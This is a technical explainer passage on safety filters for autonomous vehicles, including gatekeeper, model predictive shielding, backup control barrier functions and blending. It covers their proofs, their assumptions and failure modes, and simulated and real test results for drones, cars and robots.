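The proof has three parts. The first shows that a valid candidate is safe for ever, although the computer has simulated only T_S + T_B seconds of it. Agrawal and Panagou give the short version:

- Until t_k + T_S + T_B, the simulated vehicle is in space that the map shows as safe, and by the perception assumption that space really is safe.
- At t_k + T_S + T_B, it is in the backup set.
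- From then on, the backup controller steers. It keeps the vehicle in the backup set, which lies inside the safe set at all later times.

In the drone example, the computer only needs to establish that the drone enters a circle that clears the boundary. Every later lap follows the same circle, so the computer does not need to simulate it. The inequality that van Wijk and colleagues proved for a straight fence establishes this clearance for a drone in a steady turn.

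The second part shows by induction that every committed trajectory is safe. The first trajectory is safe because it passed the check. Suppose the trajectory committed in round k is safe for all later time. If a new candidate passes the check in round k + 1, it becomes the committed trajectory and is safe by the first part. If none passes, the trajectory from round k stays committed, and it is safe by assumption.

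Without disturbances, the vehicle stays on the committed trajectory. A newly committed trajectory starts at the vehicle's actual state, and one kept from an earlier round passes through that state because the vehicle has been following it. The tracking error is therefore zero at the start of each round and stays zero until the next, so the vehicle's real path consists of consecutive pieces of safe trajectories.

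The induction requires the search to succeed only in the first round, and it never requires the planner to find a good plan. The proof also uses only half of the perception assumption, that space marked as safe is safe. The other half, that updates never withdraw safe space, ensures that the stored trajectory would still pass a recheck against the newer map.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

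The induction needs a valid trajectory at the start. If somebody switches the system on when the drone is 120 m from the boundary and flying straight at it, no circle of 110 m radius keeps the 20 m margin. Every candidate fails and there is no stored trajectory to fall back on, although a 45° bank, with its 64 m radius, would still keep the margin. Agrawal and colleagues start their helicopter simulation by committing to the fallback alone, with T_S = 0. They need a separate step for this because their search never tries T_S = 0.

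**A wrong map.** Suppose that at 18 s the drone's camera detects a mast on its stored circle. The planner still proposes to fly straight on, so every candidate fails. The rule then returns the stored trajectory, which leads into the mast. The algorithm doesn't check the stored trajectory again because, under the perception assumption, it can't have become unsafe. A vehicle that may discover obstacles late needs either a more cautious map or a further emergency response outside the algorithm.

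The assumption that the planner works matters least for safety. If the planning software crashes at 5 s, the drone has already committed to switching to its backup controller at 15 s. It then starts circling 225 m from the boundary, which is earlier than necessary but safe. The same happens if the planner is a learned policy that produces nonsense, as long as the simulation correctly predicts how the vehicle would respond.

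A drone that tracks its planned trajectory poorly can cross the boundary. Suppose there is a 3 m/s tailwind that the model omits. The drone holds its airspeed, so its ground speed is 28 m/s. At 15 s it has flown 420 m, and a candidate with two more seconds of straight flight still passes the check in simulation. No candidate passes at 16 s, and at 17 s the drone begins its turn at 476 m, 6 m further than the simulation predicted. The wind then carries the circle about 22 m towards the boundary before the drone has turned away. The drone crosses the boundary by about 7 m, and with a constant bank it would drift about another 80 m on every lap. The 2024 paper replaces the plain check with a stricter one that keeps a margin for such errors.

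If the vehicle must eventually leave its backup set, as a hovering drone must when its battery runs low, the safety argument holds only until then. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) fixes this by adding the limited resource to the simulation. A candidate trajectory passes only if consumption stays within the limit throughout and the trajectory ends at a place where the resource can be renewed, such as a charging station for a battery-powered drone.

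Cherenson and colleagues' own example is a simulated fixed-wing drone without satellite navigation, whose uncertainty about its position grows until it sees a known landmark. Every committed trajectory therefore ends at a landmark. To find good fallback routes, the computer grows a tree of paths outwards from each landmark, which gives it a route back from many points. The researchers use the same induction as before, but must also assume that the vehicle can stay at the landmark and keep the resource renewed there.

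### Following a wildfire

The first test, published with the 2022 version, was the simulated wildfire flight from the previous section. Every ten seconds the helicopter received a thermal image that showed the fire within 1 km, so it flew about 150 m on a committed trajectory between images. Agrawal and colleagues chose this slow rate to make the task harder. The nominal plan and the fallback each lasted 120 seconds.

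Agrawal and colleagues compared gatekeeper with the ordinary planner alone, with FASTER and with a *backup filter*, which mixes the planner's command with the fallback's command at every moment. They adapted FASTER and the backup filter, which were designed for other problems, to the fire.

| Method | Closest approach to fire | Average distance | Average speed | Median computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
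| Planner alone | 32 m inside | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | 27 ms |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | 79 ms |
| Backup filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | 0.9 ms |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | 3.4 ms |

The backup filter did badly on the mission because the planner steered along the edge of the fire while the fallback steered directly away from it, so any mixture of the two commands pushed the helicopter outwards. With gatekeeper, the helicopter followed the planner's command exactly until the switch time, which it rarely reached. Each run of the backup filter takes less computing time than a run of gatekeeper, but the filter has to run at every control step, 20 times for each run of gatekeeper, so it uses about five times as much computing time overall.

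In the simulation, Agrawal and colleagues also tried a more cautious assumption, doubling the assumed limit on the fire's spread from 8 to 16 km/h. The helicopter then stayed 148 m from the fire on average, 37% further than before, and its speed fell by 19% to 12.1 m/s. These changes seem modest for a limit twice as high, at least around this one fire.

### Quadrotors among obstacles

The second set of tests, new in 2024, used a small quadrotor that had to reach a goal through unfamiliar surroundings, mapping them as it flew with a depth camera that had a range of 8 m. The planner treated unseen space as free, so it could propose routes into unexplored areas. The drone could fly towards those areas, but the check treated unseen space as blocked, so every committed trajectory ended in a stop inside space the camera had already seen. The nominal part of the trajectory lasted up to 2 s and the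 stop another 2 s.

In simulation, the drone flew 54 m at a target speed of 1 m/s through corridors with randomly placed cylinders. There were 15 such worlds, five at each of three levels of difficulty. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues built a filter based on model predictive control. Over a 2 s horizon, it searched for the trajectory closest to the nominal plan that stayed inside the same known-safe space and ended at rest. The drone did not collide in any world with either method. The table shows averages for each level.

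| Worlds | Goal reached, predictive control | Goal reached, gatekeeper | Average speed, predictive control | Average speed, gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.86 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| Medium | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.68 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Hard | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.51 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the average speeds were similar, which is true across all 15 worlds combined. But in the easy worlds gatekeeper was clearly slower, averaging 0.35 m/s against 0.90 m/s in one of them. This may be because a search over one number can only shorten the nominal stretch, whereas predictive control can bend the path slightly and keep going. In the hard worlds gatekeeper was faster and reached the goal more often. With five worlds at each level, either pattern could be partly chance.

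The difference in computing time is much clearer. According to the paper's introduction, gatekeeper is roughly 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control. The results for the individual worlds are a little better, with median times of 14 to 57 ms for predictive control and 3.2 to 3.4 ms for gatekeeper, a ratio of between 4 and 17. The slowest single computation matters more for a real vehicle. Predictive control took more than 150 ms at least once in every world, while gatekeeper never took more than 13 ms. The version on the real drone ran 20 times a second, which leaves 50 ms per round.

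According to the paper, gatekeeper can also handle the drone's full nonlinear dynamics, which the predictive controller simplified. The quadrotor tests do not demonstrate this because they too used a simplified model for the check. The full model had performed worse, according to a footnote, because of communication delays between the two onboard computers. The helicopter simulation did use a nonlinear model.

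For real flights, Agrawal and colleagues built an 820 g quadrotor that did all its mapping, planning and checking on board. In the run they describe, the planner first sent the drone towards a gap 0.45 m wide. The drone is 0.30 m across, but the check required 0.58 m to allow for map resolution and tracking error. No candidate trajectory through the gap passed, so the drone stopped and turned on the spot to look around. The software placed a virtual obstacle on the route to keep the planner from proposing it again. This happened nine times before the planner found a wide enough route, and the drone reached its goal without a collision.

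Without the virtual obstacles, which are an addition to the algorithm, the drone would have hovered in front of the first gap. The safety proof also does not rule out jerky flight. A plan that jerks the drone back and forth can pass every check, as long as each jerk ends in a safe stop. In the flights, Agrawal and colleagues sometimes saw their planner change its route abruptly, although the drone managed to follow. They considered only static obstacles and expect moving ones to be difficult. If the map had to account for anything nearby possibly moving, the known-safe space could shrink to nothing, and no candidate would pass.

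## Choosing when to switch to the fallback

Several candidate trajectories with different switch times may pass the check at the same time. In the drone example, the computer always stored the one with the latest switch. Other rules exist, and the choice of rule affects how often the vehicle abandons its nominal plan and how long it may travel without a fallback it could start immediately.

Suppose a car doing 25 m/s in the outer lane of a motorway catches up with a lorry doing 20 m/s in the inner lane. The car's fallback manoeuvre is to cross the inner lane and stop on the hard shoulder. The lorry blocks the way between 20 s and 28 s. Before that, the car can pull in behind the lorry, and afterwards it can pull in ahead of it.

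### Testing only the next step

In *model predictive shielding*, the computer tests only one switch time, the next control step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed this method for neural networks that learn to steer by trial and error in a simulator. At each step, the computer simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of the backup controller. If the simulated vehicle reaches the backup set without leaving the safe set, the real vehicle carries out the learned command; otherwise, it carries out the backup controller's.

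The safety proof is again by induction. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If the check passes, the simulation has shown that the next state is recoverable too. If the check fails, the backup controller takes the next step, and the vehicle stays recoverable because it is already on its way to the backup set under that controller. As long as the model is exact, the vehicle can start its fallback from its current state, so the computer doesn't have to store a trajectory.

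The car in the example never gets past the lorry under this rule. Just before 20 s, one more step would let the lorry block the fallback, so the car begins to pull over behind it. As the car slows and drops back, the check passes again and the car speeds up, until the lorry is about to block the fallback again.

Bastani tested the method in simulation on a cart that must move right while balancing a pole. The learned policy kept the pole up in runs of 200 steps, the length it had trained on. In runs of 1,000 steps its safety score fell to almost zero, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. Bastani also tried a backup controller that could hold a resting cart steady but could not bring a moving one to rest. With this backup, the shielded policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because almost every command would have taken it out of the recoverable set.

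### Shielding when the disturbances are random

Bastani's proof assumes an exact model. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, allow for random disturbances of limited size. The computer runs the same check K times with newly drawn disturbances, and the vehicle follows the learned policy only if all K runs succeed. If the true chance of failure is more than ε, then all K runs succeed with a probability of less than (1 − ε)^K. The designer makes K large enough to push this below a second small number δ:

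$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)} \right\rceil$$

With both numbers at 5%, K is 59, and a decision for the cart took 0.39 s on average. With both at 1%, it took 3.03 s. An earlier method, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019), needed 57 s and about 33 minutes for the same two settings. Li and Bastani sped it up with shortcuts that invalidate its guarantee. Even 0.39 s is slow for a vehicle, since a car at 25 m/s travels almost 10 m in that time. Running the simulations in parallel could reduce the delay.

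The 5% limit on risk applies to each decision, so the risk over a journey with thousands of decisions can be much higher. To limit the risk over unlimited time, the computer has to allow less risk at each successive step, so that the sum stays finite. By the paper's formula, keeping the total risk to 5% requires 114 simulations for the first decision and about 18.5 million for the 200th. Bastani and colleagues expect engineers to use constant values instead and accept a guarantee per step.

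Staying safe can also mean failing the task. In a simulation of a bicycle riding past two obstacles, every shielded run was safe, but in about half of them the backup controller took over and the bicycle made no further progress. Bastani and colleagues think an obstacle was probably in the way. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with a planner that chooses recovery actions that also help complete the task.

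### Taking the latest switch that passes

With gatekeeper's backward search, the car gets past the lorry if its planning horizon is 10 s. At 15 s, a ten-second stretch fails the check because it would end at 25 s, with the car beside the lorry. The longest stretch that passes the check is five seconds, after which the car would pull in behind the lorry at 20 s. At 18 s, a ten-second stretch passes the check because it would end at 28 s, when the car has cleared the lorry. The committed switch time moves from 20 s to 28 s, and the car overtakes.

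The planning horizon has to span the whole blocked period. With a horizon of 6 s, the longest stretch considered at 20 s would end at 26 s, when the car is still beside the lorry, so the car would pull over behind it as it does under shielding. Kim and colleagues warn that gatekeeper can behave almost like shielding if the horizon is too short or the grid of switch times too coarse.

The valid switch times in this example form two groups with a gap between them. A quick search that repeatedly halves the interval could miss the later group, so the computer has to try the values one by one. With one value per 0.1 s control step and a 10 s horizon, there are 100 candidates. If the backup horizon is 12 s and every candidate fails, the search simulates about 1,200 s of fallback, compared with 12 s for shielding. The candidates don't depend on each other, however, so Kim and colleagues propose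 checking them all in parallel and taking the latest that passes, which gives the same result.

### When the filter leaves the plan alone

To compare such methods, Kim and colleagues define the *filter-inactive set*, which contains all states in which the safety filter passes the nominal command on unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions. Let 𝒱(T_S) be the set of states from which the candidate with a nominal stretch of T_S seconds passes the check, and let Δt be the control step. Then the two sets are

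$$I_{\text{shielding}} = \mathcal V(\Delta t), \qquad I_{\text{gatekeeper}} = \bigcup_{0 < T_S \le T_H} \mathcal V(T_S)$$

Shielding's set lies inside gatekeeper's as long as Δt is no longer than the planning horizon. For any state in shielding's set, the candidate with T_S = Δt passes, and gatekeeper can also choose this candidate. Gatekeeper therefore finds at least one valid switch time and does not change the command.

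The proof requires Δt to be one of the switch times that the computer tries. In the drone example, the computer tried only whole seconds, so the drone began its turn at 18 s although the exact limit was 18.8 s. A shielding filter with a control step of 0.1 s would have let the drone fly straight for most of another second. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using multiples of the control step as switch times. The proof also compares the filters state by state, but over a whole trip the two filters lead the vehicle to different places, so the proof alone does not show which will intervene less in total.

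Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference between gatekeeper and shielding with a simulated vehicle that has to pass a round obstacle. The nominal controller follows a line above the obstacle, and the backup controller steers to a line below it. From many positions, switching immediately would take the vehicle through the obstacle, but the vehicle could safely pass the obstacle first and then cross to the lower line. In these positions, gatekeeper does not change the nominal command, but shielding does.

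Their comparison also covers backup control barrier functions, which change the nominal command just enough to keep the vehicle in the recoverable set. The result here is weaker: Gatekeeper is sure to leave the command unchanged only in states where the barrier filter does so both there and in all nearby recoverable states. From such a state, the vehicle can follow the nominal plan for a short time and remain recoverable, so a switch at the end of that time is valid. At the edge of the region where the barrier filter is inactive, the nominal plan may be about to leave the recoverable set, and there may be no such interval. Even where there is one, it may be shorter than the first step of the grid.

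### Taking the cheapest switch

The latest switch isn't always the best one. Suppose an aircraft's planned route runs through a keep-out zone. If it turns away after six seconds, it has to swing wide and spends the last four seconds of its ten-second horizon an average of 100 m off the plan. If it turns away after four seconds, it can pass the zone closely and spends the last six seconds about 50 m off. Agrawal and Panagou therefore let the designer choose a running cost L for departures from the plan. L is zero whenever both the state and the command match the nominal plan, and positive otherwise. The cost of a trajectory is

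$$J = \int_{t_k}^{t_k+T_H} L \, dt$$

and the computer picks the valid candidate with the lowest J. If L is the square of the distance from the plan, and the distance stays constant at those averages, the late turn costs 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the early one 6 × 50² = 15,000. The computer chooses the early one.

The latest-switch rule is a special case of minimising J. If L is 1 when the vehicle is off the plan and 0 otherwise, J is the time spent off the plan. Switching as late as possible minimises this time, provided the fallback does not rejoin the plan.

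The same cost shows how far the chosen trajectory can be from the best possible one. Let t_s be the moment of the switch. Up to t_s the candidate matches the nominal plan and costs nothing, so its total cost is that of the fallback part alone:

$$J_{\text{can}} = \underbrace{\int_{t_k}^{t_s} L\,dt}_{=\,0} + \int_{t_s}^{t_k+T_H} L\,dt = \bar B$$

Let J_opt be the lowest cost of any trajectory that respects the constraints and ends in the backup set. It can't be negative, because L never is. It can't exceed J_can either, because the candidate is itself such a trajectory. Hence

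$$0 \le J_{\text{opt}} \le J_{\text{can}} = \bar B \quad\Rightarrow\quad J_{\text{can}} - J_{\text{opt}} \le \bar B$$

In the example B̄ is 15,000, so even a perfect optimiser could improve the result by no more than that. Over the ten seconds, this corresponds to a typical distance of about 39 m from the plan. The computer can calculate B̄ in flight and raise an alarm if it becomes too large. The bound is often loose, because if a zone lies across the route, every safe trajectory has to leave the plan and the true optimum is also above zero. The bound also requires a nominal plan that the vehicle can follow exactly, which the 2024 version of gatekeeper did not require.

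Agrawal and Panagou state that the candidate is optimal if it passes the check, its switch time has the lowest cost, and the fallback from each possible switch time is the lowest-cost one available. The last condition is hard to meet because finding the lowest-cost fallback for an immediate switch is almost the same problem as finding the optimal trajectory. The proof also has a small gap. The optimal trajectory may take the whole period T_H + T_B to reach the backup set, but a fallback has only T_B seconds from the switch. The optimal trajectory could therefore leave the plan early, take longer than T_B to reach the backup set, and not be among the candidates. Letting every fallback run until the end of the full period would close the gap.

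Agrawal and Panagou used the least-cost rule in the formation flight through 24 engagement zones, with distance from the planned position as the cost. The computing time of 3.61 s can't include the roughly 13 s for the leader's path, but the total would still be far below the 302.65 s that the general trajectory optimiser took. The followers strayed about as far from their planned positions as they did under the optimiser. The control-barrier-function filter slowed the aircraft down and caused larger deviations. It even pushed the leader off its path, because the path, though safe, approached a zone faster than the filter allowed.

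The optimiser's violations may be partly due to an unfairly short planning horizon of 0.5 time units, in which an aircraft covers at most half a length unit. A longer horizon might have helped, but would have required even more computing. Gatekeeper also benefited from a backup set that suited the task unusually well, because the leader's path ran close to the followers' intended paths.

### A hallway and a highway

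Kim and colleagues compared the filters in two further simulations. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to reach a goal in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway moves through it at 3 m/s and starts again from the left each time it reaches the end. The nominal controller drives the robot towards the goal. The backup controller drives it into a side pocket to wait, or keeps it at the goal if it is already there. The planning horizon is 10 s, the backup horizon 12 s and the control step 0.1 s.

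The highway simulation uses a car model with eight state variables and realistic tyre forces. The nominal controller keeps the car in its lane at 10 m/s, and the lane is clear. The fallback is to move to an empty lane two lanes over, but another vehicle is moving in the lane between. The planning horizon is 6 s, the backup horizon 3 s and the control step 0.05 s.

| Task | Method | Nominal command kept | Average switch time found | Goal reached | Average computing time |
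|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | – | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 1.30 ms |
| Highway | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | – | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Shielding | 67.5% | 0.03 s | yes | 2.64 ms |
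| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 3.63 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper, parallel | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, the robots using shielding and the barrier filter retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle came near. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass, and then drove to the goal. On the highway, shielding and the barrier filter made the car change lanes unnecessarily, while gatekeeper let it continue straight.

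The average switch time on the highway was 6.00 s, which is the whole planning horizon, so the first candidate must have passed every time. This explains why the one-by-one search was almost as fast as the parallel one there, while in the hallway it took about eight times as long. The table gives average times, but a real vehicle has to be ready for the slowest search.

Each figure is an average of only five trials, which differed in the robot's starting conditions, and Panagou, one of gatekeeper's developers, is also an author of the comparison. The size of the gap depends heavily on the fallback. The car's own lane on the highway was clear, so if the fallback had been to brake to a stop in that lane, shielding would probably have passed the nominal command at every step. Stopping from 10 m/s within the backup horizon requires only 3.3 m/s² of braking. A stationary car on a highway may not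 count as safe, but the result reflects the use of a lane change as the only fallback as much as it reflects the choice of switch time.

### What late switching gives up

A car that can switch to its fallback six seconds from now may be unable to switch immediately. From 20 s to 28 s, the overtaking car has a committed trajectory but can't start its fallback because the lorry is in the way. If the car's forward sensors fail at 22 s, the stored trajectory keeps it in the outer lane for another six seconds, or 150 m, before it pulls over. If a vehicle ahead suddenly stops in the outer lane, every candidate may fail, leaving the car with a stored trajectory that leads straight into that vehicle.

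Under shielding, the car would still be behind the lorry and could move to the hard shoulder at once. Shielding cannot guarantee safety against surprises either, since an unexpected obstacle could also appear on the fallback route. But it keeps a fallback within one control step at all times, which helps with any surprise that affects only the nominal plan.

The safety proof for gatekeeper excludes such surprises through its perception assumption, which requires a known limit on the speed or acceleration of moving obstacles (Agrawal and colleagues). If that assumption holds, the car never needs a fallback before 28 s, and refusing to overtake would gain nothing. The case for switching late therefore depends on how good the predictions are. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) applies a similar condition to another planner, whose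 control can keep a robot from being at fault only if the robot first senses and predicts correctly over a sufficiently long horizon.

Late switching requires longer predictions. In the hallway, gatekeeper has to predict the obstacle's position for up to 22 s, in which the obstacle moves 66 m, while shielding has to predict it for 12.1 s. On the highway, gatekeeper has to predict 9 s ahead and shielding just over 3 s. The simulated obstacle in the hallway kept a constant speed, which real traffic does not. A neighbouring car that may accelerate by up to 2 m/s² could be 81 m ahead of its expected position after 9 s, but only about 9 m ahead after 3 s. A computer that treats all of that space as occupied will reject many late switches, so gatekeeper will lose part of its advantage.

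The least-cost rule can't account for this risk on its own. Its running cost is zero whenever the vehicle follows the plan, so eight seconds beside a lorry without an immediate fallback add nothing to it. A designer could limit how long the vehicle may go without an immediate fallback, for example by rejecting any candidate that leaves it without one for more than three seconds. The vehicle would then stay behind the lorry but could still pass a parked car, which leaves it without an immediate fallback only for a moment. Alternatively, the designer could add a second fallback, such as hard braking in the outer lane, to cover the time beside the lorry.

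### Returning to the nominal plan

A vehicle can leave its fallback before finishing it. In Bastani's example, a running robot slows down under the backup controller and starts running again as soon as the check passes, without first stopping. In the formation flight, followers that had turned towards the leader's path returned to their planned positions once they were past a zone.

Returning to the planner at the first opportunity can make the vehicle stutter. Suppose a car is braking and will stop 2 m before the point where it must stop. Four times a second, it checks its planner's proposal to hold the current speed. Once the car has slowed to 8 m/s, holding that speed for another quarter of a second uses exactly the spare 2 m, so the proposal passes and the car releases its brakes. At the next check it has no distance to spare, so it brakes again. This is safe, but the passengers feel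 a pointless jerk, and with a noisy estimate of distance the car could do this repeatedly.

The simplest remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to nominal driving than for continuing it. While the vehicle follows its nominal plan, the computer accepts any valid switch time. Once the vehicle has begun the fallback, the computer accepts a new candidate only if it contains, for example, at least two seconds of nominal driving. This doesn't weaken the safety proof, which never requires the computer to accept a new candidate once it has stored a valid one. Bastani uses the same freedom when he treats a check that runs out of time as failed.

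Switching between fallbacks can cause similar trouble. In Li and Bastani's version of shielding, the computer keeps the fallback plan it made when the backup controller took over, and makes a new one only if the old one no longer passes the check. Without such a rule, a car that has started to pull over could receive a slightly different stopping place at every step.

If the minimum stretch is two seconds, a robot will stay in its pocket when the gaps in traffic allow only one and a half. The minimum also doesn't help if the planner keeps proposing the same impossible route, because the vehicle will set out each time the check allows it and turn back at the same place. The virtual obstacles in the quadrotor flights were there to break this cycle.

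## Taking over part of the control instead of all of it

A vehicle that switches to its fallback abandons its nominal plan completely. The car heading for the wall goes straight from no braking to full braking, although braking earlier and more gently would also have kept it safe. Two other methods change the nominal command only partly. They also simulate the backup controller from the current state, but they compute a number that shows how close the vehicle is to losing its fallback, instead of a pass or fail.

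### The smallest margin along the fallback

The computer takes the smallest value of the margin h along the simulated fallback. It also needs to know whether the fallback ends in the backup set, for which it uses a similar function h₀ that is non-negative inside the backup set and negative outside:

$$H(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T_B} h\big(\varphi(\tau,x)\big),\;\; h_0\big(\varphi(T_B,x)\big)\Big\}$$

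H is zero or more exactly when the fallback stays safe and ends in the backup set, so the recoverable set contains the states with H ≥ 0. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the backup horizon is long enough for it to stop, only the first part matters, and H is the gap that remains between the stopped car and the wall:

$$H = d - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

At 20 m/s, a car 43 m from the wall has a margin of about 10 m. At 33 m the margin is zero.

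### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function* restricts how fast a margin may fall. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The constant α, in units of one per second, sets how strict the rule is. The distance d alone does not work as a barrier function for the car, because d falls at the speed v regardless of how the driver is using the pedals at that moment. With d as the barrier function and α = 1, the rule would let the car hold 20 m/s until it was 20 m from the wall, which is 13 m past the last point where it could stop in time.

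A *backup control barrier function* applies the rule to the simulated fallback instead. If the car holds its speed, its predicted stopping point moves towards the wall at 20 m/s. Under full braking the stopping point stays where it is. At an acceleration u in between, it moves at v(u + 6)/6, so the rule becomes

$$\frac{v\,(u+6)}{6} \le \alpha H$$

At 20 m/s with a margin of 10 m and α = 1, the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the planner commands a constant speed, the filter applies exactly 3 m/s², the permitted command closest to the planner's.

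For a general vehicle, the filter can't apply the rule to H directly. H is a minimum, so it has a kink wherever two moments of the fallback are equally close to a violation, and at a kink its rate of change is undefined. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, therefore apply the rule to each predicted state separately. Write x̂(s) for the state that the simulation predicts for clock time s if the backup controller takes over now, at time t. The filter then solves

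$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u\in U}\; \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$$

subject to

$$\frac{d}{dt}h\big(\hat x(s)\big) \ge -\alpha h\big(\hat x(s)\big)\ \text{ for all } s\in[t,\,t+T_B], \qquad \frac{d}{dt}h_0\big(\hat x(t+T_B)\big) \ge -\alpha h_0\big(\hat x(t+T_B)\big)$$

If the command enters the vehicle's model linearly, this is a *quadratic program*, because it minimises a squared distance under conditions that are linear in u. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably. The vehicle carries out u* for one control step, and then the filter simulates the fallback again.

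### Why there is always a solution

An ordinary barrier function can require a command beyond the vehicle's limits. Under the rule on d, the car would be 20 m from the wall with no permitted command that satisfies the rule. The backup version avoids this because the backup controller's own command always meets the conditions.

If the vehicle follows the backup controller, it moves as the simulation predicted, so the prediction for any fixed clock time stays the same. The margin at that time then changes at a rate of zero, which satisfies the rule whenever the margin is not negative. The condition on the end of the fallback is different because the end moves forward as time passes. It moves within the backup set, where Chen and colleagues assume that the designer has chosen α large enough for the backup controller to satisfy the rule. The backup command also lies within the input limits, so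 the program has at least one solution at every state with H ≥ 0. In the car example, u = −6 makes the left side of the condition zero.

The proof holds only if the model is accurate and the vehicle starts in its recoverable set. Robust versions, such as *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), tighten the conditions to allow for unknown model parameters or errors in the estimated state.

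### What the calculation costs

To write down the conditions, the computer has to know how today's command will shift every predicted state. A command first changes the current state, and a change in the current state then spreads through the rest of the simulated path. A car that is 1 m/s faster now, for example, will be 2 m closer to the wall after two seconds of the same braking. For a vehicle with n state variables, a matrix Q(τ) of n × n such numbers describes the effect on the state τ seconds ahead. The computer obtains it by solving

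$$\frac{dQ}{d\tau} = J\big(\varphi(\tau,x)\big)\,Q, \qquad Q(0)=I$$

alongside the simulation, where J contains the derivatives of the vehicle's model under the backup controller. The simulation alone has n equations and the matrix adds n². For the eight-variable aircraft model that van Wijk and colleagues use, that makes 72 equations instead of 8, at every control step. The backup controller must also be smooth, so abrupt limits on its commands have to be rounded off.

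In Chen and colleagues' measurements, however, solving the quadratic program took longer than the simulation. For a car model with three variables, the simulation took 1.4 ms and the program 3.6 ms. For a quadrotor model with 16 variables, they took 4.9 ms and 28.3 ms. The filter cannot impose a condition at infinitely many moments, so it samples the fallback at intervals, and each sample adds a condition to the program. The filter doesn't check positions between samples. A car at 20 m/s with a sample every 0.1 s can be 1 m from the nearest sampled position, so the designer must add about a metre of margin.

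Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, replace all these conditions with a single one. They approximate the smallest of N sampled margins z₁, …, z_N by a smooth function:

$$\operatorname{softmin}_\rho(z_1,\dots,z_N) = -\frac1\rho \ln\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\rho z_i}$$

This value never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most ln(N)/ρ. With 100 samples and ρ = 10 per metre, the shortfall is at most 0.46 m. A larger ρ reduces the shortfall but makes the function bend more sharply near the kinks of the true minimum. A single condition is also less restrictive than one for every sample, since only the smallest margin has to stay positive. At each step, Rabiee and Hoagg check how much room the input limits leave for meeting the condition, and as that room shrinks, their controller shifts continuously to the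 backup command.

### Blending the two commands

*Blending* does without the quadratic program and the matrix Q. The vehicle receives a weighted average of the nominal and backup commands, and the weight λ depends only on H:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{nom}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,H)}$$

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used this formula on a modified F-16. The designer chooses β, which has units of one per metre if H is a distance. Far from any constraint, λ is close to zero and the pilot or planner has nearly full control. At the edge of the recoverable set, H is zero, λ is one, and the backup controller has full control.

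The safety proof rests on that last fact. Suppose the vehicle left the recoverable set. At the last moment inside, it would be on the edge, and from then on H would be zero or negative, so the backup controller would have full control. But the backup controller keeps a vehicle that starts on the edge inside the recoverable set, which contradicts the assumption. The blended command also respects the input limits, because an average of two permitted accelerations is itself a permitted acceleration. (This requires the nominal command to be within the limits, and a set of permitted commands without gaps.)

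Averaging a left and a right swerve is less dangerous here than it was for the lorry, because the controller only averages them while the vehicle still has margin. If the planner would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average may steer the vehicle straight at the obstacle for a while, but the fallback takes over completely while it can still avoid a collision.

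The table shows the three methods for the car at 20 m/s when the planner commands a constant speed, with β = 0.1 per metre and α = 1 per second. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 20 m/s at that point.

| Margin H | Distance to wall | λ | Blending | Barrier filter | Switching at the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 83 m | 0.007 | −0.04 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 53 m | 0.14 | −0.8 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
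| 10 m | 43 m | 0.37 | −2.2 m/s² | −3.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 5 m | 38 m | 0.61 | −3.6 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 0 m | 33 m | 1 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

A larger β makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With β = 0.5, λ is only 0.08 at a margin of 5 m, so the car brakes at 0.5 m/s² there and must do nearly all its braking after that.

### How they compare with a full switch

The two methods intervene gradually, whereas a switching filter takes over abruptly. This matters most for a vehicle that operates near a constraint for a long time. If a pilot keeps steering towards a geofence, a switching filter repeatedly turns the aircraft away and hands back control. A barrier filter can let the aircraft fly along the fence, because it corrects only the part of the command that would reduce the margin too fast.

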